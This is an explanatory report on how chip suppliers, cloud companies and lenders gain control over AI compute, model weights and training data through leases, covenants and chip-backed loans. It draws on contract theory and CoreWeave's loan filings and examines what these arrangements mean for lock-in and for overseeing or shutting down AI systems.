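# How suppliers and lenders control AI compute, model weights and data, and what that does to lock-in and oversight

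## The assets, the parties and the meaning of control

Companies that train large AI models use hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Most cannot buy this much equipment with their own money, so they rent most of it from cloud companies, take investment from their suppliers, and use data centers that banks and investment funds have paid for. The contracts for these deals give each party certain powers over the chips, the trained model and its training data. These powers affect whether an AI company can change suppliers and who could detect and stop a dangerous AI system.

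A company that trains AI models is a *developer*. Two of the best known, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both estimates have wide ranges, 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic.

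### Chips, weights and data

*Compute* means the chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers and power they need. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power connections and $5.6 billion for the equipment inside. So about two thirds of the money goes into equipment that newer chips can soon make obsolete.

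Whoever has a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if need be by unplugging the network cable or the power. A chip can also do only a limited amount of work, so one company can't use capacity that another is already using. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls these properties excludability and rivalry, and contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which people can copy almost for free once they are public.

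*Model weights* are the file of numbers that training produces. Each number, or parameter, affects how the model turns an input into an output, and nobody can run the model without the file. The file is easy to copy, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. A thief would then need far less hardware than the developer did, perhaps a few dozen chips to run one copy, according to the 2024 study. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, notes that for many companies the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor with a stolen copy could offer the same service at almost no extra cost.

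The legal status of model weights is less clear than that of a chip. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights, and argues that coverage is unlikely because copyright requires a human author. A developer may therefore have to rely on secrecy and contracts to keep others from using its model.

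Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Much of it belongs to someone else. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by the bankruptcy lawyers Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, points out that companies often train on customers' data, licensed collections or openly licensed material with conditions attached, and so may not have full rights to it. Bankruptcy does not expand those rights, so whoever buys a failed company's business gets the data subject to the same restrictions.

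Rights in training data can extend to a model's weights. Lawyers disagree about whether a model that can reproduce a book contains a copy of it. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that it does, because the weights are a stable file from which someone could recover the text. If so, copying the model may itself infringe the author's rights, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains.

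Compute, model weights and data differ in what a creditor gains, and the borrower loses, when the creditor takes them. A creditor that seizes chips deprives the borrower of them, but one that obtains a copy of the weights may leave the borrower still running the model. A creditor that takes over a licensed data archive may have no permission to use it.

### Who supplies and who lends

A *supplier* provides chips, cloud capacity or data, and sometimes finances the developer that buys them. Nvidia is the largest chipmaker, but Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from all three. Cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them out. The biggest buyers are *hyperscalers*, the few technology companies that operate vast data centers. Epoch AI calculates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,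 up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave also rent chips to developers. Data suppliers include publishers, archives and firms that label examples for training.

The roles overlap. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it.

A *data-center owner* may be the cloud company, or a property developer or infrastructure fund that leases the building out. The building's owner does not necessarily own the machines in it.

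A *general lender* provides money but no input to AI. Banks lend from their own balance sheets. A *credit fund* lends money raised from investors, usually on privately negotiated terms, and often accepts risks that a bank would refuse. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans as Asia's $8.2 trn AI buildout gathers* that credit funds made most of the early loans for buying chips in Asia. Banks have lately joined them, with key roles in loans of about $3.8 billion to three data-center companies. Insurers invest in such debt and also take on part of the risk that a borrower will not pay. Some have neared their limit for data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. Bondholders buy a company's debt in tradable pieces.

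In practice, a supplier can withhold something the developer needs immediately, whereas a general lender has mainly its contract and the courts. Some companies have both kinds of leverage. Fortune (2026) quotes a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on hyperscalers that buy stakes in AI developers while the developers commit to buying years of computing power from them. Nvidia backs the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain, which has raised fears of a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

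### The financial instruments

*Debt* is money that a borrower must repay, normally with interest, however badly the business does. *Equity* is a share in the ownership of a company. It gives its holder a claim on the profits and usually a vote, but no promise of repayment. Under a *lease*, the owner of a building or machine keeps ownership but lets someone else use it for an agreed period in return for rent. A *guarantee* is a promise to pay if another party fails to.

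*Collateral* is property that a lender may take and sell if the borrower does not pay. The lender's claim on it is a *security interest*, which is unrelated to "securities" such as shares and bonds, as Levenfeld Pearlstein's *Security Interests & UCC Article 9* (2025) explains. *Default* is a breach, usually a missed payment or a broken promise, that lets the other side use its remedies.

Those remedies can be abrupt. The New York rule is set out in the New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*. After a default, the lender may take the collateral, or may disable equipment where it stands and sell it from the borrower's premises. It needs no court order if it can do this without a breach of the peace. But taking collateral does not make the lender its owner. According to Business Law Today's *Remedies Outside the Box*, the lender must look after the property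 and dispose of it reasonably, and the borrower can still get it back by paying the debt.

BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes how large data centers often combine several of these instruments. The sponsors set up a *special-purpose company*, which separately owns the assets and owes the debt, so that trouble at the parent does not affect the assets. Investors buy its equity, credit funds and other institutions lend it the rest, and banks provide further credit lines. A hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent pays off the debt. It may also add guarantees. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that borrowing often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. The compute's user, its owner and the investors who would lose money on it can therefore be three separate groups.

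### Four meanings of control

When someone says that a company "controls" a cluster of chips, the word may mean any of four things:

- **Ownership:** the chips are the company's property.
- **Possession:** the chips are physically in its hands.
- **The right to decide:** a contract or the law entitles it to settle how the chips are used, who may use them, or whether they are sold. A power of this kind is a *control right*.
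- **The ability to act:** it has the staff, passwords, access and information to make something happen, whether or not it is entitled to.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. This distinction applies to compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Anthropic pays for the computing involved. But a developer may have no operational control over such capacity, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cautions, and so may be unable to switch it to research.

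An invented case shows how widely the four can be split among different parties. Alder, a developer, pays Birch, a cloud company, $350 million a year for five years to use 20,000 chips, or about $2 per chip per hour. The chips are in Birch's building, but they belong to Birch Chips, a special-purpose company that bought them for $1 billion and leases them to Birch. Birch put in $200 million, and Cedar, a credit fund, lent the other $800 million with the chips as collateral. Alder keeps its weights on Birch's storage and has a backup elsewhere. It trained its model partly on a news archive under licence from Dogwood, a publisher.

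| Asset | Owner | Who physically holds it | Who has the right to decide its use | Who can act in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Birch Chips | Birch | Alder, within its contract; Cedar gains rights after a default on its loan | Alder, until Birch cuts the power or the network |
| Weights | Alder, as far as the law recognises ownership | Birch, and whoever stores the backup | Alder | Alder, and anyone else with a copy and enough chips |
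| News archive | Dogwood | Birch, which stores Alder's copy | Dogwood, through the terms of its licence | Alder |

Normally, Alder decides what the chips compute, although it neither owns nor holds them. But if Birch finds a customer who will pay more, it can shut Alder out within minutes. Their contract forbids this, so Alder can sue, but its training run will have stopped before it can get a judgment or an injunction.

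Suppose instead that Birch runs out of money although Alder has paid every bill. Birch stops paying rent to Birch Chips, Birch Chips misses a loan payment, and Cedar may seize the chips. Alder could then lose its compute even though it has broken no promise and never borrowed from Cedar, unless its contracts protect it against this. Cedar would struggle to use the chips, because they are inside Birch's building and a credit fund has no engineers to run them. A claim on the chips also would not entitle Cedar to run Alder's model, even if a copy were stored next to them.

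Dogwood can end the licence and demand that Alder stop using the archive, but it cannot itself delete Alder's copy, let alone remove from the weights what the model learned from it.

### Lock-in, oversight and correction

A *switching cost* is what a customer loses by moving from one supplier to another. For Alder, it would include rewriting software for different chips, moving its data, and paying Birch for capacity it no longer uses. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs are so high that the customer stays even when another supplier is better or cheaper. It can exist without a clause that forbids leaving, and a long contract does not prove it, since the customer may be content with the supplier.

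*Oversight* is the ability to find out what an AI system does and to judge whether it is acceptable. Seeing the assets is not enough for this. Lenders, for example, want to know whether a data center is finished and has power, and Moody's *Power without delivery* recommends satellite monitoring for that purpose (Moody's has a commercial interest in such services). A satellite can show that Birch's building is complete, but not which model is running inside or whether that model is helping someone to attack a hospital's computers. The 2024 study on governing compute makes a similar point about regulators, who cannot identify the models in a data center just by locating it. To learn more, they would need the data center's owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which would reduce privacy to some extent.

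*Correction* means stopping, restricting, withdrawing, repairing or replacing an AI system. The party that can correct a system may not be able to oversee it. Birch could switch off Alder's model without understanding anything about it, while an outside tester might find a dangerous fault and be able only to report it. The effect of a shutdown also depends on the asset. If Birch cuts the power, every program on the chips stops, but Alder still has its backup of the weights and could restart the same model in another company's data center.

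### What to ask of an arrangement

The answers are often hard to obtain. The BIS report quoted in Fortune warns that the terms of such deals are "typically poorly disclosed" and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once. Some facts are on record, however, because a US lender with a claim on intangible property such as unpaid invoices generally has to file a notice to protect it, according to Chambers' *Private Credit 2026* (2026). Four questions cover most of the issues. Each needs a separate answer for the chips, the weights and the data, and each answer should distinguish what a party is entitled to do from what it is able to do.

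1. **Who can use the asset?** For how long, for what purposes, and can that party let others use it too?
2. **Who can withhold it?** This includes anyone who could cut off power, network access, software or a licence, with or without a right to do so.
3. **Who takes it on default?** Whose default counts, does any other lender have a claim on the same property, and could the party that takes the asset make any use of it?
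4. **Who can see what is done with it?** A party may see only the payments, or the building, or the amount of computing, and never the behaviour of the model itself.

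## Predicting which financier will hold control

Economists have long studied who controls a project when one party runs it and another pays for it. Anyone judging an AI deal can use their theory to predict which financier will have the final say over the chips, and when, although the theory predates the AI industry and most of it concerns factories, shops and small entrepreneurs. The prediction depends mainly on what the contract leaves open, which events shift power to the lender, and how much each financier could recover or withhold if the borrower stopped paying.

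### Decisions the contract leaves open

No contract can provide for everything that may happen in five years. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish *specific rights* over an asset, which a contract lists, from *residual rights*, which are all the others and belong to the owner. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then finds that it could sell more. If the contract doesn't cover a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

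The two sides will probably reach an agreement, since both can gain from it. But because the printer can refuse, it can demand a larger share of the profit. Ownership therefore affects how the parties divide later gains, which affects how much each is willing to invest beforehand. For the same reason, Grossman and Hart do not conclude that a company should always buy its suppliers. A supplier's manager who has lost the power to refuse has less reason to put effort into the business.

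Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce residual rights to the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer but can be cooked only on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must share the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives the chef 80, less than the 100 it would cost to learn the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, because another skipper is easy to find. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

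When a developer rewrites its software for one supplier's chips, each additional party that can shut it out of the cluster can demand a share of what that work earns. Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. A data center's power connection and the machines that depend on it are nearly useless without each other, yet in many AI deals they belong to different companies.

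Control in this sense is separate from a share of the profits, which an investor can obtain by contract without any power to decide. Control also does not by itself give the investor information. Grossman and Hart assume that a company can audit a separate supplier just as well as a subsidiary. If so, a financier that owns the chips still has to bargain for the right to find out what a developer's models do.

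### Control that passes to the lender in bad times

A contract can also make control depend on how the business is doing. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) considers an entrepreneur without money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, which economists call *private benefits*. At an AI developer, these might include scientific prestige or holding back a model that seems dangerous.

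An invented example shows why an investor and a developer might agree to share control. The investor puts 60 into the developer, which has no money of its own, and receives all the financial returns. Later, someone must decide whether to continue the business or sell it. Good and bad times are equally likely.

| | Money if the business continues | Private benefit to the developer if it continues | Money if someone sells it |
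|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Bad times | 30 | 20 | 60 |

In good times, continuing is worth 110 in total and selling is worth 80. An investor with control would still sell, and the developer has no money to pay the investor to continue. In bad times, selling is worth 60 and continuing is worth 50, but a developer with control would refuse to sell unless the investor paid it at least 20, which would leave the investor with at most 40.

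If the developer always had control, the investor would get at most 55 on average, less than the 60 it put in, so it would not invest. If the developer decides in good times and the investor decides in bad times, the investor gets 65 on average, and whoever is in control makes the choice with the higher total value.

In rough terms, ordinary debt lets shareholders decide while the company is solvent and gives creditors decision rights when it defaults (Hart 2001, *Financial Contracting*). But shifting control is not always the best arrangement. In a comment also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that the main result about shifting control holds only under an additional condition.

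Lenders gain influence well before a borrower misses a payment. Loan agreements contain *covenants*, promises about how the borrower will run its business. A *financial covenant* limits an accounting figure, such as the ratio of debt to cash flow. Breaking one is a default, so the lender may demand the whole loan back at once even if the borrower has paid every instalment. Lenders rarely do this, and usually waive the breach in return for new terms. A bank loan typically requires the borrower to meet the limits every quarter, whereas a bond usually requires this only when the borrower does something specific, such as issuing more debt. Two lenders with formally equal claims may therefore differ greatly in how often they can intervene.

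The most detailed evidence comes from Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*. They searched the filings of 8,945 US non-financial companies for reports of broken financial covenants between 1997 and 2008. They found 4,412 new violations, each by a company that had reported none in the previous four quarters. Nearly 40 percent of the companies broke a covenant at some point. In the version they published in 2012, 10 to 20 percent did so in any given year. Most violators were not close to failure. About 7 percent left the sample within a year because of financial distress, compared with 3 percent of the other companies.

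In a sample limited to larger companies, about 1.5 percent forced out their chief executive in any quarter before a violation. That figure rose to 3 percent in the quarter of the violation and nearly 4 percent in the next. Violators' assets had grown by 10 percent in the year before the violation but shrank by 6 percent in the year after.

One company, Digital Generation Systems, obtained its waiver only after its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, added a percentage point to its interest rate and halved the amount it could invest. For a developer that must keep buying compute, the limit on investment could matter most. Such limits are common even without a violation. The same three economists found explicit limits on capital spending in 32 percent of the bank loan agreements they examined for a separate paper, *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy*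 (2009).

A company that breaks a covenant is already doing badly, and might have dismissed its chief executive anyway. Nini and colleagues therefore compared violators with non-violators whose finances had deteriorated similarly. The violators were still almost 4 percentage points more likely to force out their chief executive within a year. Their annual cash flow also improved by 2.7 percent of assets relative to the comparison group, so the lenders' pressure seems to have helped many of them. The violators may have had problems that did not appear in their accounts, but that would not easily explain why the dismissals clustered right after the violation.

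The lenders' role in the dismissals is inferred, because these negotiations are private. If the inference is correct, the lenders had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over who ran the company, without the formal authority to appoint anyone.

Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found that borrowers rarely switch lenders after violating a loan covenant, even though their existing lenders offer worse terms. The lenders' actions had the strongest effect on companies for which other finance was expensive.

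In *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, Ersahin, Irani and Le (2017) used US census data to show that, after creditors gained control rights, job losses, lower investment and closures were concentrated in companies' side businesses and weakest sites. A lender to an AI developer might treat research that earns no revenue the same way, though nobody has tested this.

### What a lender can count on getting back

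A lender's threat to demand repayment is only as strong as its position if the borrower refuses. In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (working paper 1991, journal version 1994), Hart and Moore start from the fact that a lender can seize a machine but cannot force anyone to work. A borrower whose skills make the project profitable can walk away and then offer to return on better terms. Lenders foresee this and limit the debt to what they could obtain at that point.

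In the model, this amount is the larger of L and R/2. L is the *liquidation value*, which the lender would get by selling the assets or putting them to another use. R is the revenue the project would still earn if the borrower stayed, and the lender gets half of it because the two sides have equal bargaining power. In the simplest case, therefore, the debt can never exceed this amount.

Suppose a project earns 10 a year for three years and the interest rate is zero. If the assets could earn 4 a year in another use, the lender would get 12 from liquidation but 15 from bargaining. The borrower can then borrow at most 15 and repay 5 a year. If the assets could earn 6 a year elsewhere, liquidation would bring 18, so the borrower can borrow 18 and repay 6 a year. A borrower can therefore get a larger loan when the collateral is worth more in another use, and a longer one when it is more durable.

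A borrower can also raise less when most of the revenue comes late. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, a project will earn 37 over four periods, but 26 of that comes in the last, so the borrower can raise just 19 towards buying the assets. A developer that expects most of its profits years from now has the same difficulty, and needs either more equity or a lender that can recover more.

### Why a supplier may lend where a bank will not

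Suppliers often let their customers pay later, which economists call *trade credit*. *Trade Credit* (Petersen and Rajan, 1997) presents evidence that small companies use more of it when they cannot get credit from financial institutions. Like a bank, a supplier risks losing money if the customer fails, so it must have some advantage that makes the risk worth taking.

One advantage a supplier has over a bank is that it can resell repossessed goods for more. A chipmaker knows who wants used chips, and can test and repair them. *Trade credit, collateral liquidation, and borrowing constraints* (Fabbri and Menichini, 2010) builds a model on this assumption. In the model, even customers with unused bank credit buy on credit from the supplier, because they benefit from its better resale prospects. A developer that takes finance from its supplier may therefore have other sources of finance.

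A supplier can also stop delivering, which can give it an advantage over banks where contracts are hard to enforce, according to Cuñat (2006) in *Trade credit: suppliers as debt collectors and insurance providers*. The supplier also has a reason to help a customer through a temporary shortage of cash, since a customer that survives will buy again. Cuñat explains the high interest often implicit in trade credit partly as the price of this insurance.

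A supplier also learns about a customer from its orders, and may notice trouble before a bank does. Petersen and Rajan add that a supplier has an implicit stake in its customer's success, because a growing customer buys more.

Burkart and Ellingsen (2004), in *In-kind finance*, argue that a supplier may lend more freely than a bank because a dishonest borrower gains less from diverting goods than from diverting cash, which can be spent on anything. This protection is probably weaker for a chipmaker than for a cloud company, because a borrower can easily resell chips but can't store an hour of computing time and sell it later.

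Finally, a supplier provides goods rather than money. If a product sells for 100 and costs 40 to make, the supplier may lose only 40 if the customer doesn't pay.

Apart from Petersen and Rajan's evidence on small companies, these results come mostly from models, and AI deals don't fully fit them. Burkart and Ellingsen explain why trade credit is usually short-term, but AI supply deals can last for years. Fabbri and Menichini predict that suppliers will lend their customers inputs but not cash, but AI suppliers have invested cash in developers. The developer often commits to buying the investor's products, however, so the cash serves much the same purpose as an advance of goods.

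### A cluster that costs 100

Suppose Alder, the developer in the earlier example, buys a cluster for 100 from a chipmaker that makes everything in it. Alder will use it for one period, and the interest rate is zero. If Alder does not pay, a bank could recover 35 by selling the cluster, and the chipmaker could recover 60.

The first case assumes that Alder would have all the bargaining power after a default, so a lender would get no more than it could recover by itself. If Alder owed a bank more than 35, it could default and offer 35 to keep the cluster, and the bank would do no better by refusing. So the bank will lend at most 35. By the same reasoning, the chipmaker will lend at most 60. Alder has to supply the rest from its own funds, which is 65 if it borrows from the bank or 40 if it borrows from the chipmaker.

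With equal bargaining power, as in Hart and Moore's model, the cluster's earnings also affect how much each lender could lend. If the cluster will earn Alder 110, either lender could bargain for half of that, 55. The bank could then lend 55 and the chipmaker still 60, so the chipmaker's advantage would shrink from 25 to 5. It would disappear if the cluster earned more than 120. So a supplier's better resale prospects matter most when the developer is in a strong position to renegotiate.

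Under the first assumption, the chipmaker can lend more if it can also withhold future deliveries. If access to its next chips is worth 15 more to Alder than the best alternative, and the chipmaker refuses to sell to customers that have defaulted, a default would cost Alder an extra 15. Alder would therefore repay up to 75, so the chipmaker can lend 75. A bank has no deliveries to stop, so its limit stays at 35.

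The chipmaker's profit margin allows it to make a loan that it does not expect to recover in full, which amounts to a hidden discount. The margin does not make Alder repay more. If the cluster cost 40 to make and the chipmaker lends Alder the full 100, Alder will still repay only 75, but the chipmaker ends up 35 ahead. Even if Alder pays nothing and the chipmaker has to resell the cluster for 60, it is 20 ahead.

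| | Bank | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from reselling the cluster | 35 | 60 |
| Most that Alder would repay | 35 | 75 |
| Lender's cost of financing the whole cluster | 100 | 40, if the chips would otherwise go unsold |
| Gain or loss if Alder pays nothing and the lender resells | −65 | +20 |

During a shortage, another customer would have paid 100 in cash, so financing Alder costs the chipmaker 100 rather than 40. If it then had to resell the cluster for 60, it would lose 40. But a shortage also makes its threat to stop deliveries more believable, because it can easily sell the chips to someone else. In a glut, lending costs the chipmaker little, but losing the sale would hurt it more if it cut Alder off, and used chips fetch less. It would therefore be a mistake to count both the low cost of lending and the believable threat in full.

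In this example the chipmaker can lend more than the bank, so it is more likely to end up with the claim on the chips. Alder would also have more reason to satisfy the chipmaker than to satisfy a bank. But general lenders also lend against chips, as they have to CoreWeave, and a chipmaker can pass its advantage on to them. If it promised to cover up to 40 of the bank's losses, the bank could lend 75. Nvidia's guarantees work in a similar way. With such a guarantee, the bank would have the formal claim on the cluster, but the chipmaker would carry much of the risk.

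### Where the theory fits AI badly

Chips lose value quickly. Suppose the cluster's resale value to the chipmaker falls by 40 percent a year, from 60 to 36 in the first year. If Alder had borrowed 60, repayable in five equal yearly instalments, it would still owe 48 after the first, and by threatening to default it could get the 12 above the resale value written off. To prevent this, the chipmaker would need Alder to repay 24 in the first year. That is twice the equal instalment, at a time when a young developer may have little revenue.

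The chipmaker causes part of this decline in the collateral's value by releasing better chips. But those chips also make future deliveries more valuable, so over the life of a loan the chipmaker's power depends increasingly on access to new chips rather than on the old ones. A bank has no similar way to make up for weakening collateral. Even the chipmaker's advantage in resale may fail in a slump, when it might have to sell many seized clusters to the same few customers, in competition with its own new products.

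A supplier may also compete with its customers. In the models of trade credit, a supplier gains when its customer survives and buys again. SpaceX, which rents capacity to rival developers, might instead gain if one of them failed. A supplier that competes with its borrower can use seized chips itself, so it may recover more from them than a bank could and be willing to lend more. But it also has less reason to waive a breach of the loan terms, and it may learn about the borrower's plans for a new model from the borrower's orders.

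Aghion and Bolton's model assumes an investor who cares only about the money the business returns, which poorly describes a supplier that competes with the developer. If continuing the developer's business would return 70 and selling it 60, an ordinary investor would let it continue. A rival that would gain another 15 from the developer's exit would sell, because its total gain would be 75. The supplier might still decide not to sell if it had a large stake in the developer, or if the sale could scare off its other customers.

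Model weights are the hardest case because a developer with a backup can keep running its model after a lender has taken a copy. Hart and Moore define ownership as the power to exclude others, which extends to information. One of their examples is an insurance company's client list, whose owner decides who may see it. But an agent who has kept a copy can still call the clients.

Suppose sole possession of the weights is worth 50 to Alder, and Alder would still earn 30 if a lender took a copy and sold it to a competitor. Default would cost Alder only 20, so Alder could borrow at most 20 against the weights. The lender also could not seize the researchers who know how to train the next model, and without them its copy would soon be out of date.

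The lender would have more leverage only if it could stop Alder from running the model, such as through a court order, the deletion of every backup or control of the chips. A supplier that controls Alder's compute may therefore have more power over the model than a lender with a claim on the weights, as long as Alder cannot rent chips elsewhere.

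## Reading a chip-backed loan

Loans announced so far against AI chips total more than $20 billion, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's analysis of the market. Hart and Moore's model suggests that banks should lend little against assets that lose value so quickly. CoreWeave, a cloud company that had been mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum five years earlier, borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023, the first chip-backed loan of that size. The lenders were a group led by two investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone.

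CoreWeave is listed on a US stock exchange and files its main loan agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone can read them, although CoreWeave removes some names, figures and schedules. Its $3.1 billion agreement of May 2026 shows how a chip-backed loan works.

### The borrower and what it owns

The borrower under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, rather than CoreWeave itself. CoreWeave owns this special-purpose company through a chain of holding companies. The company buys the chips and holds two customer contracts. CoreWeave signed at least one of these contracts itself and then *assigned* it to the borrower, meaning it transferred its rights and duties under the contract. An amended agreement filed by CoreWeave shows that it did the same with an OpenAI contract for a loan in 2025.

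The contracts matter because most of CoreWeave's customers must pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Data Gravity reports that these take-or-pay contracts bring in 96 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, and that customers typically pay 15 to 25 percent of a contract's value in advance.

The lenders have first claim on almost everything the borrower owns, including the chips, the customer contracts and the bank accounts. They also have a claim on all the borrower's shares, so after a default they could sell the whole company, with its chips and contracts in place, instead of selling servers one by one.

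CoreWeave has guaranteed the whole debt, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), so the special-purpose company does not protect CoreWeave from this loan. The borrower also buys services from CoreWeave under a management agreement, so CoreWeave employees presumably still run the machines.

### How the money goes in and comes out

The loan is a *delayed-draw term loan*, in which the borrower takes the money in stages as it buys equipment. Before each stage, it must give the lenders' agent the number of servers, the purchase orders and a calculation of what the customer will pay for them. It can borrow 71.42 percent of the cost of buying and installing the equipment, plus fees. For equipment that costs $100 million, the lenders provide about $71 million and CoreWeave provides the other $29 million. The funding conditions also require that the equipment be at or near the data center,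 that the power be on, and that there be contracts for enough power to last as long as the customer's contract.

Customers' payments go into an account over which the lenders' agent can take control. The borrower must then use the money in a fixed order:

1. Running costs, such as rent and electricity, that fall due within 60 days.
2. The fees of the banks and agents that administer the loan.
3. Interest.
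4. Repayments of the loan itself.
5. A reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's repayment.
6. A blocked account, called a *cash trap*, but only if a serious breach of a customer contract has given either side the right to end it.
7. Other costs, including CoreWeave's management fee.
8. Payments to CoreWeave, provided that there is no default, the borrower has paid everything due and the reserve is full.

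The borrower pays for electricity before interest because chips without power earn nothing. CoreWeave collects its fee near the end, so it loses income before the lenders do. The cash trap further protects the lenders as soon as a customer relationship is in serious trouble, even if the borrower has made every payment.

Repayments are monthly and start after the borrowing period ends in September 2026. The borrower must repay any remaining balance by 15 November 2031. The agreement assumes that the equipment loses its value evenly over six years, so the loan should end shortly before the chips' value on paper reaches zero. Six years is generous compared with other estimates. Nebius, a competing cloud company, uses four, and Data Gravity notes that the investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry put the chips' useful life at two to three years.

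CoreWeave left the schedule of instalments out of the public filing, and the agreement allows a lump-sum payment at the end, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the borrower will owe when the chips are three or four years old.

### Promises, reports and default

The main financial covenant requires the borrower's income over three months, after running costs, to be at least 1.35 times the interest and repayments due in that period. This multiple is called the *debt service coverage ratio*. If it falls below 1.35, CoreWeave can repair the breach, within limits, by putting in cash.

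Other terms keep the borrower's assets and income available for this loan:

- It may take on only certain kinds of other debt, with a general allowance of $25 million.
- It may give other creditors only limited claims on its assets.
- If a customer pays damages for breaking a contract, the borrower must use them to repay the loan.
- If CoreWeave ceases to own all of the borrower, the borrower must repay the whole loan.

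Lenders that together hold more than half of the loan can waive a default.

The borrower gives the lenders operating reports, reports on construction and installation, and compliance certificates signed by a financial officer. The public filing omits the forms for these reports, but judging by their titles, they seem to cover equipment and finances. CoreWeave can prevent named competitors from buying a share of the loan, which would also keep them from seeing such reports. This restriction doesn't automatically apply to companies that compete with CoreWeave's customers.

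The agreement's terms on legal compliance cover data protection, the environment, corruption and sanctions. Another term lets the borrower spend the loan only on equipment, the reserve and fees. These terms concern the borrower's own conduct, and none sets a standard for testing an AI model or restricts what a customer may compute. Under several of them, a violation counts only if it could seriously harm the borrower's business or its ability to pay. A dangerous model would therefore matter to the lenders mainly if it led a customer to stop paying or a government to close the data center.

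A default can result from a missed payment, a broken covenant, a default on certain other debts, bankruptcy or, as CoreWeave told investors, "certain adverse events" affecting important contracts. If the lenders then demand the whole loan back within the first three years, the borrower also owes them a charge for early repayment. Interest on overdue amounts rises by two percentage points. The lenders can take control of the accounts and sell the collateral, though a bankruptcy court may delay them.

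### What the interest rates suggest

The *margin* is the interest that a borrower pays on top of a benchmark, which for these loans is the rate on overnight loans secured by US government debt. The difference between CoreWeave's lowest and highest margins in 2026 would add $32.5 million a year to the interest on a $1 billion loan.

| Loan | Size | Customers | Credit ratings | Margin, in percentage points | Length of customer contracts |
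|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $2.3bn | Investment grade | – | 6 to 8.7 (estimate) | At least as long as the loan |
| July 2025 | $2.6bn | OpenAI | – | 4 | At least as long as the loan |
| March 2026 | $8.5bn | Meta (reported) | A3 / A (low) | 2.25 | At least as long as the loan |
| May 2026 | $3.1bn | Two companies below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.5 | At least as long as the loan |
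| August 2026 | $2.6bn | Anthropic and two trading firms (reported) | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.5 | About three years on average, for a five-year loan |

CoreWeave also arranged a loan of up to $7.5 billion in May 2024. Blackstone led it, and the money went towards contracts with large companies and AI developers, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024).

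A credit rating is an agency's grade for the risk that a borrower will not pay. *Investment grade* covers the safer grades, down to Baa3 or BBB−. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised on the March 2026 loan, announced that it was the first chip-backed loan to be rated investment grade. The debt relies on contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

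The March and May loans make the best comparison because, as Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, they had the same issuer, lead banks and structure but different customers. The March loan was cheaper even though its other protections were weaker. CoreWeave guaranteed it only against specified "bad acts" (CoreWeave, 2026), and the required coverage ratio was 1.15 instead of 1.35. If the lenders had relied mainly on CoreWeave, its full guarantee of the May loan should have made that loan cheaper. If they had relied mainly on the chips, the two margins should have been similar, assuming similar hardware. The most likely reason for the gap is that the lenders had more confidence in the promise to pay from Meta, the March customer, than in those from the two May customers.

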